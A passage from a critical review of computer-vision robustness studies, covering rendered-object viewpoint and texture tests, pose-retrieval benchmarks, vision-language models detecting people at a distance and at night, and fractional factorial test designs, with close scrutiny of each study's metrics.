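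Some of that loss comes from the scoring. Eleven of the 160 objects, including three sofas and three skateboards, have no matching ImageNet label in the thesis but are still included in the exact-class score, where they almost always count as errors. No model could therefore score much above 93%.

Other objects seem unrecognisable to every network. Averaged over all networks, only 2.4% of the bus images and 1.1% of the cabinet images received a label from the right broad category. Leinberger attributes this to networks recognising such objects by texture and context. Poor 3D models could produce the same result, as with the jeeps in *PUG*. Either way, we can't learn much about the effect of changing viewpoint from an object that no network recognises in the reference image.

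The ranking of the encoders is more trustworthy than their absolute scores. Leinberger compared 28 encoder versions across many datasets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order. The correlation with his scenes was 0.89 for *PUG*, 0.83 for the home photographs of ObjectNet, and only 0.60 for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some of the 28 are variants of one encoder, so these figures rest on fewer than 28 independent models. Still, an encoder that does well on rendered objects also tends to do well on real objects photographed from odd angles.

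### Plastic objects

For a second dataset, Leinberger gave every object a plain plastic surface in nine colours and rendered each version from all five viewpoints. Colour had little effect on DINOv2-L's accuracy, which stayed between 29.7% and 31.8%. The model scored 48.1% with the original surfaces, and Leinberger concludes that removing the texture lowered its accuracy by about 17 points.

That comparison seems to mix the effect of surface with the effect of viewpoint. The plastic scores are averages over five viewpoints, including the one from above. The original-surface scores appear to come from a single viewpoint, because the scores of all five listed models are whole multiples of 1/160. The first dataset offers a fairer baseline because it shows the original surfaces from all five viewpoints.

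| Average over five viewpoints | Original surface | Plastic |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 32.6% | 30.7% |
| DINOv3-L | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.9% | 10.3% |

In this comparison, replacing the texture with plain plastic lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Some other surfaces lowered it far more, even when the object was viewed from the front. Glass lowered DINOv2-L's accuracy by 21 points and camouflage by 9, while wood lowered it by 2. Glass and camouflage make an object's shape harder to see, which may matter more than the missing texture.

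The middle-sized DINOv3 also had a strange result on the plastic dataset. It scored 26.8% on the first dataset but 8.2% on the second, well below both the small and the large version. Leinberger suggests that networks of this size rely on fine texture, though he also considers a problem in their pretraining. Neither idea explains why the network scored only 10.0% on objects with their *original* surfaces in the second dataset, when it scored 31.9% on the reference images of the first. A technical fault in that evaluation seems more likely.

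### Larger encoders

Larger versions were more accurate on the first dataset in every family where Leinberger compared sizes. Accuracy rose from 24.7% for the small DINOv2 to 38.6% for the large one, and from 15.5% to 38.3% for DINOv3. Transformers trained with class labels gained much less. Swin, for example, rose from 19.5% to 23.2%.

These figures average over all images, so they mix robustness with the ability to recognise a rendered object at all. Separating the two requires each encoder's accuracy on the reference images, which the thesis gives for two sizes of DINOv3 in the background test. The middle-sized version scored 31.9% on the reference background and averaged 32.5% on the others, while the large version scored 44.4% and averaged 41.6%. The large version was more accurate on every background, but there is no sign that it was more robust to a change of background.

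### Training on ImageNet labels

The accuracies give mixed support to Leinberger's claim that supervised finetuning on ImageNet often destroys an encoder's invariance. DINOv2 versions with ImageNet training scored 2.5 to 4 percentage points lower than the originals under k-nearest neighbours, at all three model sizes. The middle-sized CLIP model improved from 8.6% to 25.7%, and Swin and ResNet-50 improved slightly.

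The claim rests mainly on what Leinberger calls an equivariance score. If Φ(x) stands for the features of image x, then changing the scene from a to b moves the features of object i by

Δᵢ = Φ(object i in scene b) − Φ(object i in scene a)

The score is the average cosine similarity between the shifts of two different objects:

score = average of (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) ÷ (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

The score is 1 if all objects' features move in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. Leinberger interprets a higher score as greater sensitivity. For DINOv2-L, ImageNet training raised the score from 0.41 to 0.91 for background changes and from 0.11 to 0.48 for viewpoint changes.

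But the formula divides by the length of each shift, so the score doesn't measure how far the features moved. It would be 1 if a new background moved every object's features slightly in the same direction, even though the features were almost invariant, and near 0 if the background moved them far in random directions. The increase for DINOv2-L therefore can't show that invariance was lost. Even if Leinberger's interpretation were right, the finding wouldn't hold across encoders, because CLIP-L's score fell for all five factors after ImageNet training.

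The same problem affects another of his conclusions. He takes the original DINOv2-L's low viewpoint score as proof that its features stay stable when the camera moves, and is troubled that its accuracy still collapses. But a low score could equally result from large feature shifts that differ from object to object, in which case the collapse would be expected.

ImageNet training may also have left the DINOv2 encoders unchanged. The ImageNet classifiers that Meta released with DINOv2 are linear layers trained on a frozen encoder. If Leinberger used those, the two versions share encoder weights, and the differences must come from how he extracted the features.

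The accuracy ranges are more direct evidence. Between the best and worst background, accuracy varied by 7.5 points for the original DINOv2-L and by 14.4 points for the version with ImageNet training. For viewpoint, the ranges were 25.7 and 33.1 points. These differences support Leinberger's conclusion, but they concern only one encoder and have the weakness of ranges described above. His heat maps, which mark the regions that most influence a prediction, suggest the opposite. For the DINOv2 version with ImageNet training, those regions stayed on the object when the background was difficult.

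The thesis therefore doesn't settle whether finetuning harms robustness, and the 2022 study was also inconclusive on this. The thesis does show that the choice of classifier affects the score. With the middle-sized DINOv2, a linear classifier that Leinberger trained himself scored 31.6% on the rendered images, while the ready-made one scored 28.1%.

### Whether encoders keep pose information

*PoseBench* instead tests whether many of the same encoders keep track of an object's pose in their features. Yeasmin and colleagues took existing renders of 125 objects, each shown in 162 known orientations. They gave a frozen encoder a new view of an object and ranked that object's 162 renders by how similar their features were to those of the new view. If the features keep track of pose, renders with nearly the same orientation as the new view should come first.

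The ideal ranking follows from the angle d between two orientations:

relevance = 1 − d/180°

A render with the same orientation has a relevance of 1, one turned by 90° has 0.5, and one turned by 180° has 0. For symmetrical objects, the angle d is the smallest one that the symmetry allows, so a plain bowl turned about its axis counts as unchanged. The main score, nDCG@5, adds up the relevance of the first five renders, giving more weight to the earlier ones, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. A perfect ranking scores 1, but a random one scores well above 0, because any render turned by less than 180° has some relevance.

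The encoders did well when the new view was also a render. With last-layer features, and averaged over the versions of each encoder, the scores were 0.93 for DINOv2, 0.93 for MAE and 0.90 for CLIP. With real photographs, they fell to 0.74 for DINOv2, 0.71 for MAE and 0.63 for CLIP. On average, about 8% of the top five renders were more than 90° from the true orientation when the new view was a render, and 44% when it was a photograph.

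*PoseBench* measures how much pose information an encoder keeps, which is different from how robust it is to pose changes. A perfectly pose-invariant encoder would do no better than chance. An encoder that preserves the angle precisely could score close to 1 and still support a robust classifier.

Features can evidently encode an object's orientation and still separate classes poorly, as MAE shows. It came close to DINOv2 on *PoseBench*, and its large version was the best single choice for 41 of the 125 objects when the queries were renders. But in the 2022 study, a linear classifier on frozen MAE features recognised only 21% of held-out objects even in their canonical pose.

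Model size also mattered in Leinberger's classification test but not in the test on photographs. On photographs, the smallest DINOv3, with 21 million parameters, scored 0.777, and the giant DINOv2, with 1.1 billion, scored 0.771, a difference that chance could explain. In Leinberger's test, the small DINOv3 was less than half as accurate as the large one.

For renders, the best features usually came from a layer slightly less than halfway through the network. For photographs, the best layer tended to be later, possibly because the middle layers encode pose most precisely while later layers are less affected by differences between renders and photographs.

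One explanation discussed earlier for why robustness fails to spread between classes is that a classifier uses an unusual pose as evidence for the classes shown in varied poses during training. This shortcut requires pose information in the features. Current encoders' features still contain it, so the shortcut should still be available. The evidence is indirect, though, because Yeasmin and colleagues compared features of small image patches, and classifiers usually use a summary of the whole image.

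### Vision-language models at a distance and in the dark

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and produces a text answer. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models of this type with up to 8 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o mini and YOLO11x, a conventional object detector. They rendered one person in an outdoor scene, by day or at night, with the camera 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres away. The task was to determine whether a person was visible.

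The table shows six of the models. Macro-F1 averages one score for the "yes" cases and one for the "no" cases, so a model that always answers "yes" can't exceed 50.

| Model | Day, 5.4 m: accuracy | Day, 23 m: accuracy | Night, 23 m: accuracy | Night, 23 m: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 75.6% | 48.5 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 99.1% | 81.7% | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 99.9% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 75.4 |
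| InternVL3 8B | 100% | 79.6% | 62.3% | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 73.8% | 60.3% | 60.2 |
| YOLO11x | 95.1% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 45.0 |

Most of these models lost accuracy with distance, and all of them lost more in the dark. Parameter counts did not predict the losses well. InternVL3 8B lost 20 points between the nearest and farthest daytime images, while Gemma 3n E4B, which is about the same size, lost 1.

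Gemma 3 4B's perfect daytime scores are weak evidence that it can detect people. Yee and colleagues report only accuracy for the daytime images, which suggests that every one contains a visible person. If so, a model that always answers "yes" would score 100%. At night, when some of the correct answers are "no", the model's macro-F1 was below 50, so it probably says "yes" to almost every image. Gemma 3n E4B did well on both measures, so its robustness looks real.

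Small differences between models' night scores may reflect wrong labels. A "yes" counts as correct only if a human could make out the figure, but people judged only 2,000 images. A program trained on those judgements labelled the rest, and its labels matched people's about 90% of the time.

Distance resembles the 2022 size factor, except that the background shrinks along with the person as the camera moves away, and the person is left with few pixels. At 23 metres there are about 44 pixels per metre, so someone 1.7 metres tall is about 75 pixels high in an image 1,080 pixels high. Many models then shrink the image further before processing it, and some of the drop in scores may come from this step rather than from how the network handles small objects. Because of these differences, and because the task is a yes-or-no question about people, these scores cannot be compared with the 2022 gaps.

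Yee and colleagues used eight camera directions and four camera heights, but they report accuracy only as an average over these viewpoints.

A second task, naming the person's action, did include a human comparison. The score is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the correct phrase. One volunteer, who labelled 300 images, scored 0.94 at 5.4 metres and 0.83 at 23 metres. The best model scored 0.84 and 0.83 at those distances. The human was clearly better up close but no better at the longest distance, where people also can't see enough detail. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single volunteer, and the scores fall in a narrow range, with even the weakest models scoring at least 0.75.

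None of these results describes the leading multimodal models of 2026. Yee and colleagues chose small, fast models, and the only commercial model they tested dates from July 2024. Leinberger excluded models that answer in text because those models' results can depend on the wording of the question.

### Changing several factors according to a plan

Most of the tests so far changed one factor at a time, so they can't show whether two changes together do more harm than expected from each alone. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes using fractional factorial design, a statistical method that tests only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

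With five factors and two values each, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Sarkar writes that eight of them are enough to measure each factor's own effect without interference. For five factors that is too few. Suppose the eight images contain every combination of pose, size and background, with each value coded as −1 (canonical) or +1 (changed). The plan must then derive the other two factors from these, for example

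lighting = pose × size

position = pose × background

The light is then changed exactly when pose and size are both canonical or both changed. If small, rotated objects are harder than the separate effects of size and pose would suggest, the extra difficulty will be mistaken for an effect of lighting. A design with 16 images avoids this problem.

Such joint effects are likely, since Abbas and Deny found that accuracy under combined changes is roughly the product of the accuracies under each change alone. If rotation and shrinking each leave 60% of the original accuracy, multiplying gives 36% for both together, whereas subtracting both losses gives 20%.

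Sarkar's experiments did not test the saving in images, because the analysis used balanced samples of 5,000 and 400. They tested whether the method can find planted faults. In the first experiment, a network learned to name simple white shapes from 30,000 images in which each shape had its own horizontal position and only a few of 40 orientations occurred. For each factor, Sarkar then calculated

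F = variance of the errors between the factor's values ÷ variance within them

A factor that makes no difference has an F of about 1. Orientation had an F of 45.9 and horizontal position 2.1, so both planted faults showed up. But size had an F of 5.8, although Sarkar had not planted a fault in size or listed it as one. Because that is higher than the F for horizontal position, someone who didn't already know the faults could easily have picked the wrong factor.

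Sarkar then trained the network further on images aimed at the two faults, which raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Training it instead on the same number of images with all factors varied evenly raised accuracy to between 82.4% and 85.1%. In this small test, varying every factor worked better than targeting the diagnosed faults.

Based on a second experiment with simple scenes, Sarkar warned that making a network less sensitive to one factor can make it more sensitive to others. Extra training to make the features invariant lowered F for background from 89.8 to 9.8 but raised F for camera angle from 2.2 to 134.5. However, F is a ratio and can be large when the remaining errors are tiny. The network's segmentation score, which measures how well it outlines objects on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.948 to 0.998 over the same training. Camera angle may therefore explain most of the remaining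 error while barely lowering the score. The accuracy gap for each camera angle would show whether the network had become less robust.
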